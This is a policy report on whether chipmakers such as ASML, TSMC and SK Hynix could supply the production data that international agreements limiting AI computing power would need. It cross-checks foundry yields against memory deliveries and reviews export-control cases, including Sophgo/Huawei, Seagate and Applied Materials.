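# Private Chipmakers as Monitors of International Agreements on AI Computing Power

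## The companies an agreement on AI computing power would depend on

A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits, tracks or licenses the computing power used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). None is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several. The drafts all start from the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, called AI accelerators, which very few companies can make. Anyone who could count the chips as they left the factory and track them to their owners would have a good idea of who could break the rules.

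A chipmaker has to know how many wafers it processed last month and for which customer, because it bills for them. Governments mostly lack such figures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalog of ways to check compliance, knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips then in existence, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI could locate the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

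An agreement would probably set up a treaty body, an international organization that receives declarations from member countries and checks them. To do this, it would need the companies' figures, directly or through a government. A company whose records or reports others rely on in this way is a monitoring agent.

### From the lithography machine to the server

Nvidia, an American company, designs the Blackwell accelerators but does not fabricate them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Other designers include AMD and Broadcom, which are also American. All three order their chips from a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs.

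The foundry here is TSMC, in Taiwan. It prints the chip's circuits by coating a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material and projecting a pattern onto it, layer after layer. The coarser layers need deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine in the world.

TSMC's position is nearly as strong. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated that TSMC earned 75 percent of the revenue of foundries that make chips for outside customers in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6 percent and China's SMIC at 5. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a similar figure for the previous quarter from a rival firm, TrendForce. Both figures include many older and simpler chips. For the most advanced processors, Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share at around 90 percent.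 They add that most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants supported.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so an accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent.

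Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion. Counterpoint forecasts that Samsung will become the largest supplier in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). As an outsider, Bernstein had to work from South Korea's regional export statistics. Its analysts matched the regions to each company's plants and divided export value by weight to judge how advanced the products were. When they saw that 22 percent of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia, they had to infer which company had sent most of it, a question Samsung and SK Hynix could each have answered from their own shipping records.

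Packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a shared base, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its monthly CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers. Some of the overflow goes to specialist packaging and test companies, which US rules call OSATs. After testing, the accelerator goes to a server maker and then to a cloud company or an AI developer. The risk of diversion grows once it leaves the few companies that made it, because a permitted buyer may pass it on to a forbidden one.

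China has the beginnings of a separate supply chain. SMIC fabricates processors there, and in the third quarter of 2026 the memory maker CXMT held 9 percent of the overall market for DRAM, the type of chip stacked to make HBM. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese chain already produces some notable AI chips. A treaty body could learn little about this chain's output from the order books of TSMC and SK Hynix, so it would need Chinese companies to act as monitoring agents for that part of world production.

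### What the proposals expect of production monitoring

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of each new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and processor through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer, until it is installed in a declared data center. A plant whose output the treaty body could not track would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was in place. Member countries could sell chips to each other by default, with the treaty body recording each sale. Sales of chipmaking equipment would not be allowed by default, because a machine can make chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. Any sale to a non-member would face a presumption of denial. The members that govern the agreement could also cap yearly production.

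The draft leaves the monitoring methods, and the definition of an AI chip plant, to an annex that does not yet exist. Its nearest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Chips are harder to inspect because, as Scher and colleagues concede, an inspector can learn little about what a chip can do from its appearance. They think today's AI chips are still recognizable from their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Because these are features of the design, an inspector at a foundry's gate would probably have to learn them from the order, the design data and the shipping papers, all of which belong to the foundry or its customer.

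The earlier catalog by Scher and Thiergart comes closer to saying what companies would do. They propose that:

- companies at key points in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier;
- firms keep chain-of-custody records, documenting each transfer and each period of storage as components move along the chain;
- inspectors visit the fabrication plants (fabs), audit inventories, interview employees and install cameras;
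- intelligence agencies and an international body track raw materials and major equipment, EUV machines included.

They expected the tracking of materials and equipment to take one to three years to develop. They were more confident about new chips than old ones, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. But they also assumed that governments would be strongly committed to the agreement, and they planned for cheating by a state that might spend billions on evading it. A company's reluctance to disclose its orders is a different problem, which more cameras would not solve.

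Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these two. They counted six that call for tracking chip production, three that call for inspecting fabs, and only two that call for both. Four proposals therefore call for tracking production without listing fab inspections, which seems unworkable unless the companies supply good records.

The paper judges that following every chip from fabrication to installation, restricting transfers and halting production at any untracked fab would be technically sufficient today, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers to watch. If all else failed, governments could stop production. But the paper notes that "Legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed," and these could prevent even a technically sound tracking system from working. A foundry may have promised its customers secrecy, or fear that they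 will move to a competitor that reports less. A government may object to foreign officials inspecting the records of its most important company.

### Three ways a company becomes a monitoring agent

A company might volunteer to report, either to win favor with regulators or to design the reporting system itself rather than have one imposed on it. US export rules already include a small voluntary disclosure. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that its product would fall under those controls if it went to certain buyers. But a company that volunteers chooses what to hand over and can stop when reporting becomes awkward.

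A chipmaker might be compelled to cooperate by its home government, the one where it has its headquarters. Treaties normally bind states and leave each state to bind its companies. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote matching regulations. Nvidia and Micron have their headquarters in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and TSMC in Taiwan. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Taiwan would follow the agreement without signing it.

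A foreign government might also compel a chipmaker to cooperate. The US government already does this to foundries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, requires them to vet certain customers and report on some of the advanced chips they make.

How a company reports its figures matters because it determines who sees them first. If TSMC sends its figures under American law to the US government, whose own chips the agreement is supposed to limit, China would have reason to ask whether it was getting all of them. The reporting route also affects what a company can tell its customers, because a company that reports voluntarily has to defend that choice and can't point to a legal order.

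### How Washington binds companies abroad

Most export controls apply to goods that leave the country imposing them, but the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that never enter the United States. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to US export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it is produced by a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself such a product.

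The foreign direct product rule applies based on how a company made an item, regardless of the item's parts. A separate American test, the de minimis rule, is based on how much of a foreign product's value consists of controlled US content, with a threshold of 25 percent for most destinations. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters, stresses that a product with no American content can still fall under the foreign direct product rule. A Japanese or European tool used to make the product also counts if the toolmaker built it with the specified American technology.

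For chips, that condition is almost always met. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which added rules on chipmaking equipment, states that American tools are so common in fabs that one can presume the maker of any integrated circuit used at least one of them.

An item made with American tools needs a US license only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to a listed destination or that a listed company is part of the deal. Suppose a company headquartered in China asks TSMC, which uses American tools, to make an accelerator powerful enough to be on the US control list. TSMC needs a license even if the customer wants delivery in a third country. SK Hynix and Samsung are in a similar position with HBM, which BIS added to the list in December 2024. Penalties can be heavy, and Hamamoto cites a published $300 million settlement over hard disk drives.

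The December 2024 rules can cover ASML's machines, because they can apply to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains even one integrated circuit made with American tools, and any modern lithography machine contains many circuits. But BIS exempted shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, reasoning that these governments can control such equipment themselves. The United States therefore claims authority over ASML's machines but leaves the Dutch government to control their export. The exemption depends on where the exporter ships from and where it has its headquarters, so a sale through a subsidiary elsewhere could lose it. Older rules for particular companies on BIS's Entity List, such as Huawei, depend on who takes part in the deal, whatever country the machine comes from.

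The rule would not provide all the data a compute agreement needs, because BIS designed it to stop certain sales and an agreement needs a count of all of them. Hamamoto reports that BIS enforces the rule on advanced chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. That leaves out an accelerator that TSMC makes for a data center in Texas. An amendment of January 2025 extended the rule on advanced chips to every destination in the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the amendment, but the text was still in the regulation in October 2026, so the US government might extend its control over TSMC without writing much new law.

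The purpose of these rules would also have to change. BIS wrote them to slow China's advance in chipmaking, but under an agreement that included China, it would use them to collect figures partly for China's benefit. The statute behind the rules allows export restrictions that significantly further American foreign policy, which looks broad enough to cover a treaty, though no one has yet tried to use it for that.

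## What each company can and cannot see

A law can only make a company report what it knows. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix keep close track of their own work, but they know much less about what happens after delivery. None of them alone could tell a treaty body how many AI accelerators exist or who has them, though TSMC and the memory makers together could estimate the number fairly accurately.

### ASML and its machines

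ASML's most useful record for a compute agreement is its list of EUV machines. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (2026), the company told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 it had produced, including 26 decommissioned ones. ASML monitors the machines online and says nobody else can transport them.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be in China. ASML answered that it had never shipped one there. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that ASML also said an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could easily move one, let alone run it, without the company noticing. By early July, Lutnick had published no evidence and the Dutch government was not investigating, but some people briefed on the claim still called it "not unfounded."

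Something similar could happen whenever a government doubts a monitoring agent. ASML's list may be entirely accurate, but Washington had no independent way to check it. A treaty body could at least inspect the 314 machines that remain in service. Parts would be harder to check, because a list of finished machines does not cover a part that a supplier sold to someone else. Some experts thought that EUV components might have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, and the company's *2025 Annual Report* puts the number of suppliers at 5,100.

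ASML also learns a lot from maintaining its machines. According to *Customer Support*, a recruitment page, ASML has more than 10,000 engineers working on more than 5,000 lithography machines in customers' fabs, most of them older DUV models. *Customer support*, an ASML page for chipmakers, explains that a stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute, so the company uses diagnostic data to predict faults. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes an EUV engineer in Arizona who starts each day with a "pass-down report," a summary of customers' problems over the previous 12 hours and what the night team did about them. The Taipei Times (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML could shut down an EUV machine remotely. ASML declined to comment.

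A treaty body could use ASML's records to learn where advanced chips can be made and whether the lithography machines are working, but not to count AI chips. ASML's engineers can check that a machine is printing accurately without knowing whether the pattern is for a phone processor or an AI accelerator, or which company ordered the chip.

ASML has less control over DUV machines. SMIC and Huawei have used them to make processors that once required EUV, by printing a single layer in several passes, which costs more and produces more errors. Tom's Hardware reported that some older DUV machines in China were getting upgrades through the grey market, so ASML's records of those machines are presumably no longer accurate. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would restrict ASML's servicing of the hundreds of DUV machines already in China. That might slow Chinese chipmaking,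 but it would also end many of the visits through which ASML learns the machines' condition, making Chinese production harder to monitor.

China may eventually have EUV machines that ASML did not build. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and most industry experts thought a fully functional version could take a decade.

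### TSMC and its orders

TSMC comes closest to knowing how many accelerators the world makes. It made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. For each product, TSMC has to know which process to use, how many wafers it started, how many chips passed their tests and where to send them. It is extending its factory software from its fabs to its packaging plants so that it can manage production from the wafer to the individual die, the small rectangle of silicon that becomes a chip.

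TSMC's customers can already use a portal called TSMC-Online to look up the yield of their wafers (the share of dies that work) and follow an order through fabrication, packaging, testing and transport. They can also generate custom reports that feed into their own systems. Producing a quarterly report for a government or treaty body might not be much harder technically.

Only authorized TSMC staff may see a given customer's production data, so the company would have to loosen some internal rules to compile it. TSMC's annual report does not name even its biggest customers. It lists the two that brought in 19 and 17 percent of revenue in 2025 as Customer A and Customer B.

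Totals for a whole fab would be of little use to a treaty body. TSMC's four largest fabs can process more than 13 million wafers a year, on everything from decades-old technology to its 3-nanometer process. An order of 10,000 wafers is less than a thousandth of that but could yield a couple of hundred thousand accelerators. The treaty body would therefore need figures for each product, which are the figures customers most want to keep private.

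TSMC knows who placed an order, but often not who will use the chips. In the risk section of its annual report, TSMC states that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into the final use or user, and that customers or third parties may divert chips without its knowledge. Such a diversion has probably happened at least once. In October 2024, TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for one customer, Sophgo, might have reached a restricted company.

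A shipping address doesn't solve the problem, since it may belong to a packaging plant or a warehouse. TSMC also works with eight "value chain aggregators," design-service firms that help customers take a chip from design to production. A buyer who comes through one of them may be harder to vet.

TSMC may also be unsure what it is making. It knows which manufacturing process it used, but BIS found that a customer could misstate a chip's performance in ways a foundry would struggle to detect. Contracts may forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and even the file does not always show how the chip will perform.

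The risk is greater when another company does the packaging. BIS gives the example of a customer who orders a die with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then hires a packaging and test company to build it into a more powerful product. The foundry would have an accurate record of an unremarkable chip, and only the packaging company would know about the finished product. The packaging company might not know that the customer had told the foundry something else.

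### SK Hynix and its memory

Like any supplier, SK Hynix has to know how many memory stacks of each type it sold, who bought them and where it delivered them. Most stacks go to a packaging plant, often TSMC's, even when the buyer is a chip designer such as Nvidia. A treaty body could therefore compare SK Hynix's delivery records with the packaging plant's receipts, which should match.

SK Hynix may know which accelerator a customer plans to build with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but once it delivers the stacks to a packaging plant, it doesn't know whether the plant used them, stored them or ruined them. It also has no record of what Samsung and Micron delivered to the same customer. SK Hynix has only about half the HBM market, so a treaty body would need reports from all three companies.

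TSMC can check some of SK Hynix's figures. Every stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits on a base die, a chip that connects the memory to the processor. In 2024, the two companies announced that SK Hynix would use TSMC's technology in the base dies for its HBM4 generation. SK Hynix therefore can't make more HBM4 stacks than it has base dies from TSMC.

Samsung would be harder to check because it makes memory, runs a foundry and packages chips. If a customer used Samsung for all three, the reports a treaty body compared would all come from the same company.

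### Checking one order against another company's figures

The following order is illustrative, but its proportions are those of Nvidia's Blackwell B200, which combines two very large dies with eight HBM stacks. A foundry processes 10,000 wafers, each 300 millimeters across, and prints dies of 800 square millimeters on them. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies per wafer:

N ≈ πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

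Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. The first term, 88.4, is the wafer's area divided by the area of a die. Subtracting the second term, 23.6, accounts for the incomplete dies around the edge and leaves 64.8, or 64 whole dies.

The formula slightly overestimates the number of dies per wafer, because fabs can't use the outermost few millimeters. If the unusable rim is 3 millimeters wide, the number falls to 61, which would lower the final count by 10,500 accelerators. The foundry knows the exact layout, and an inspector could settle the question by counting the dies on one finished wafer.

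An inspector can't settle the yield so easily. The table follows the order at 70 percent and at 75 percent.

| Quantity | Who has the figure | At 70% yield | At 75% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Foundry | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dies printed | Foundry | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Good dies | Foundry and customer | 448,000 | 480,000 |
| Accelerators (two dies each) | Packaging plant and customer | 224,000 | 240,000 |
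| Memory stacks (eight each) | Memory makers and packaging plant | 1,792,000 | 1,920,000 |

Suppose the true yield is 75 percent and the foundry reports 70 percent. Its wafer count is correct, and cameras at the factory gate would confirm it, but the report omits 32,000 good dies, enough for 16,000 accelerators.

The memory makers' reports could expose this. Finishing the extra accelerators would require buying another 128,000 stacks. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron report deliveries of 1.92 million stacks for an order that should have needed 1.79 million, the treaty body can ask the packaging plant where the extra stacks went. To hide the accelerators, the foundry would need the memory makers to understate their sales by 128,000 stacks. The foundry's report is also a check on the memory makers. If one of them left 128,000 stacks out of its report, the foundry would appear to have made 32,000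 more good dies than there was memory for.

Without the memory figures, a treaty body would have to trust the yield that the foundry reported. The customer can see the yield on TSMC's portal, but a customer who was hiding accelerators would be unlikely to correct a false figure. A change of five percentage points would not be suspicious in itself, because yields also change for innocent reasons. They usually rise as engineers gain experience with a product, and a die with a few defective parts may count as good if the customer is willing to sell it as a slower model.

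ASML could not detect the extra dies, because they come from the same wafers and take no extra machine time. Its records would be too coarse to reveal even a hidden order of 10,000 wafers. If an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, one machine could do the EUV work for the whole order in about six weeks.

Sixteen thousand accelerators are only about 7 percent of the order, but they could matter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators, but might miss smaller ones. Someone could divide the hidden accelerators among several of these smaller data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might be able to spread one large training run across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

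### What the comparison would miss

Companies keep spare memory, which makes small discrepancies hard to interpret. If the 10,000 wafers were one quarter's production, the 128,000 surplus stacks would amount to six and a half days' supply, which a customer could explain as building up a reserve. But if the foundry repeated the false report every quarter, the supposed reserve would reach 26 days' supply after a year, and an inspector could ask to see it. The comparison is therefore much better at catching repeated false reports than a single one. A treaty body would also need an opening inventory, since a customer that had stockpiled dies and memory before the agreement could assemble them later without buying anything.

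Differences in timing can also distort comparisons between the companies' reports. An advanced wafer spends months in the fab, and its memory may reach the packaging plant in a later quarter than the one in which the foundry started the wafer. With production growing 10 percent a quarter, comparing the wrong two quarters would produce a larger gap than a five-point difference in yield. The companies would have to report by batch, or at least agree on which date to use.

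A company can also hide accelerators by reporting them as scrap. The comparison can reveal that a foundry has overstated its number of bad dies, but not that a packaging plant has overstated its failures, because a failed package uses up good dies and memory together. Suppose the plant in the example reports that 3 percent of its packages failed when only 1 percent did. It could keep 4,480 working accelerators, and the foundry's and memory makers' figures would still agree. To detect this, inspectors would have to count the rejected packages or watch the plant destroy them.

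The comparison also depends on knowing how much memory each product uses. The same 1.79 million stacks could supply 224,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or nearly 299,000 with six, as on Nvidia's older H200. Some AI chips use no HBM. Cerebras, an American company, sells a processor that takes up most of a wafer and has its working memory on the chip. TSMC makes this processor and could report it, but SK Hynix would have no memory sales to compare with TSMC's report.

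Chinese production is the largest gap, because the order books of TSMC and SK Hynix do not cover it. According to The Economist, some American experts believe that China could make millions of advanced chips with its DUV machines, far more than any plausible error in TSMC's yield figures would account for. Products that combine Chinese parts with parts from TSMC or SK Hynix would be easier to notice. If a Chinese processor used smuggled SK Hynix memory, the treaty body would find memory stacks with no matching TSMC dies, and if a TSMC die used Chinese memory, it would find dies with no matching stacks.

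Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for leading AI chips today, so a treaty body would probably know which Chinese plants to ask about. If SMIC and CXMT agreed to report, the body could compare their figures as it would those of TSMC and SK Hynix. But SMIC and CXMT share a home government, so they could coordinate a false report more easily than TSMC and SK Hynix, which have different ones.

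## How the companies have complied with export controls so far

A treaty body could rely on companies' figures only if the companies knew whose chips they were making and admitted their mistakes. No compute agreement has tested whether they would. The nearest evidence is their record under export controls, which also require a company to know its customers and refuse some of them. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML have worked under such controls for years, as have several other suppliers that paid penalties.

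### TSMC and Sophgo

Huawei makes phones, network equipment and AI processors, and it used to buy its most advanced chips from TSMC. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and in August it widened the rule again. TSMC has said it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

Huawei still needed dies for its Ascend AI processors. In 2023 and 2024 Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered a suitable die from TSMC as if it were Sophgo's own product. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the orders came to roughly $500 million of wafers. That was about a third of one percent of TSMC's revenue over the two years, so the orders would hardly have stood out.

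In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronic products apart, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. The die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* (April 2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the finding, and it notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that month. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

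The US government reacted within weeks. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips made with 7-nanometer or newer processes. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of restricted companies, and BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule to prevent similar chip orders.

There is no public evidence that TSMC knew where the dies were going. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, thought TSMC should have refused the order anyway, because the design was for AI and the customer was headquartered in China. Some TSMC engineers might also have recognized the design as a successor to the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the 2020 ban. But TSMC lets only authorized staff see a customer's production data, and the people who handled Sophgo's order may never have worked on Huawei's.

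Heim estimated that nearly three million dies reached Huawei, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the number at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that it was more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. These figures may be consistent, since the officials gave only a minimum. TSMC must have the exact number, because it billed Sophgo for the wafers.

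Even the lower estimate would have supplied Huawei for more than a year. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend processors in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C, which joins two dies. If the others used one die each, Huawei needed about 1.46 million dies for the year. At that rate, two million dies would have lasted about 16 months, and 2.9 million about two years.

A treaty body that counted TSMC's wafers would have counted these dies correctly but attributed them to the wrong owner. Comparing the order with memory deliveries, which nobody was doing in 2023, might have exposed the mistake. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had all reported no deliveries for Sophgo's product, an inspector would have had good reason to visit Sophgo.

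### Whether the case has closed

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. BIS usually begins a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which gives it 30 days to respond. No such letter to TSMC has become public.

Later accounts leave it unclear whether TSMC was fined. Notebookcheck, a technology site, wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for the nearly three million chips, but did not name a penalty.

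TSMC is very unlikely to have been fined $1 billion before 2026. In February 2026, BIS (2026) announced a $252 million penalty against another company and called it the second-highest it had ever imposed. Seagate, a maker of hard drives, had already paid $300 million in 2023, so BIS could not also have imposed a larger fine on TSMC by then. In August 2026 Moolenaar still described the $1 billion as a potential penalty, so the case was apparently still open 22 months after TSMC reported it.

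TSMC has become more cautious. According to Moolenaar's letter, it cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In November 2026, BIS told foundries that they could no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC then reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag decade-old manufacturing processes*). The pause threatened the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars, which have little to do with training AI.

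Export control agencies want foundries to refuse doubtful orders. A treaty body might see a drawback in these refusals, because a Chinese designer that gives up on TSMC will probably take its order to SMIC, and TSMC's records will no longer cover it.

### SK Hynix memory in Huawei products

In September 2023, a year before the Sophgo case, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and identified memory from SK Hynix. SK Hynix said it had not done business with Huawei since the US restrictions began and was investigating. SK Hynix does not appear to have published its findings.

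Where phone memory ends up is a poor guide to whether its supplier is honest. Distributors buy the chips in bulk and resell them, and one phone maker's surplus can end up in another's product, so SK Hynix's chips could have reached a Huawei phone even if the company obeyed every rule.

More important for a compute agreement, TechInsights found older-generation HBM and TSMC's dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that TechInsights had analyzed the same die a year earlier, so this was not a new leak. Samsung and SK Hynix said they had stopped dealing with Huawei after the restrictions, according to Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator.

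SK Hynix may not have broken any rule here either. BIS put HBM on the control list only in December 2024. Before then, SK Hynix needed a license if it knew or had reason to know that Huawei was part of a deal, but it could generally sell HBM to an unlisted Chinese company. Huawei seems to have used that time to build up a supply. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), CSIS reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production.

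SK Hynix could probably trace the memory at least as far as its first buyer, by using the markings on a stack to identify the batch. It has not publicly reported doing so, and BIS has announced no charges against it. An agreement could require this kind of trace whenever a memory maker's parts turn up in the wrong product. This would be a modest demand, since the company would have to look up a past sale but not disclose all its orders.

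### ASML's disputes with Washington

The complaints against ASML mostly concern sales that were legal when it made them. In 2023 the Dutch government was introducing license requirements for the more advanced DUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers wanted as many as they could get before the rules tightened. ASML sped up some deliveries, which frustrated the US government, according to TechSpot, a technology site summarizing a Bloomberg report from June 2026.

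A Dutch book about ASML, published in November 2025, claims that the company had an understanding with governments in 2023 about limiting DUV sales to China and did not keep to it. The book also claims that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China.

ASML rejected both claims in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025). It called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect and misleading, and said the same of the claim that it "would or did consciously and willingly break any agreement" with the Dutch, American or any other government. That wording leaves open whether there was an informal understanding and whether ASML's sales went beyond what American officials thought they had agreed. Outsiders can't tell who is right without a published text or number.

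If ASML did offer to be a foreign government's "eyes and ears," then at least one key company has been willing to monitor its customers voluntarily. Even if the book's claim is false, ASML considered it damaging enough to its reputation to deny it publicly. A company that reported on its customers under a published legal duty would not need to deny doing so.

ASML has also given way when a government asked directly. It held Dutch licenses to deliver some advanced DUV machines to China until January 2024, but canceled a few of the shipments at Washington's request in the last weeks of 2023. The Dutch government then partly revoked the license. Within about a year, ASML had hurried some machines out before the deadline and held others back. It seems to have shipped whatever the law allowed until someone with authority told it to stop.

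Sending EUV machines to China is clearly prohibited, but in 2026 a suspicion arose that one had reached the country. After Commerce Secretary Lutnick raised it with ASML's leaders in April, the company circulated a paper in Washington, "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China," that gave its count of the machines.

TechSpot reports that senior American officials claimed to have evidence that ASML had shipped transport equipment and other components for EUV systems to Chinese customers. The officials refused to produce records, citing the sensitivity of the information, and ASML denied sending China any equipment specific to EUV. Customs declarations and ASML's shipping records might settle the dispute, though a count of complete machines can't.

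The officials also would not explain why they had taken no public action if they believed this. No government has publicly charged ASML with an export violation.

Legal sales continue to cause friction. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China pointed to reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (*Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). In his letter, Moolenaar (2026) asked the State Department to press the Dutch government to close what he called a loophole, and to prepare an American measure as a backstop. The word "loophole" implies that the sales would be lawful.

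### Suppliers that kept selling to keep a customer

Other companies' cases are better documented because BIS publishes its findings when it settles. Two of the largest penalties went to American companies that had found an interpretation of the rules that would let them keep selling.

When the rule on Huawei took effect in August 2020, three companies supplied most of its hard drives. Two of them stopped supplying Huawei, and a Senate committee later identified them as Western Digital and Toshiba, Rappler reported. The third, Seagate, announced in September 2020 that it would continue, and it later signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Huawei, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations*. Seagate shipped Huawei 7.4 million drives, worth more than $1.1 billion, in about a year.

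Seagate had announced the sales itself, so nobody had to uncover them. Even so, 31 months passed between the announcement and the $300 million penalty, which BIS (2023) described as its largest standalone administrative penalty. Seagate's competitors had read the same rule and concluded that it prohibited such sales, so Seagate gained their business until it stopped selling.

Applied Materials, the big American toolmaker, took a less visible route. It makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and it had long shipped them from Massachusetts to SMIC. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes what happened when BIS began to restrict SMIC:

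- In spring 2020 the company's trade team started discussing a "dual-build" process, in which staff would partly build each machine in Massachusetts and finish it in South Korea.
- On September 25, 2020, BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it needed a license to send SMIC this kind of equipment.
- The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea.
- Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters by way of South Korea, without licenses.

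The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. Employees manually overrode the block whenever a machine passed an internal checklist for "substantial transformation," the idea that enough work abroad changes a product's country of origin. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules.

The company was also applying for licenses to ship the same kind of equipment directly, but it feared that SMIC would not wait for the licenses. One manager warned that competitors were already "knocking on their door." Losing the implanter sales would have cost the company $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion a year.

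It is unclear how deliberate the violation was. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says BIS cited evidence of active evasion, but the order itself repeatedly calls the company's view of the law a misunderstanding. Both could be partly right. The trade team may have believed its test was correct, but it had strong reasons to want it to be, and nobody at the company seems to have checked with BIS.

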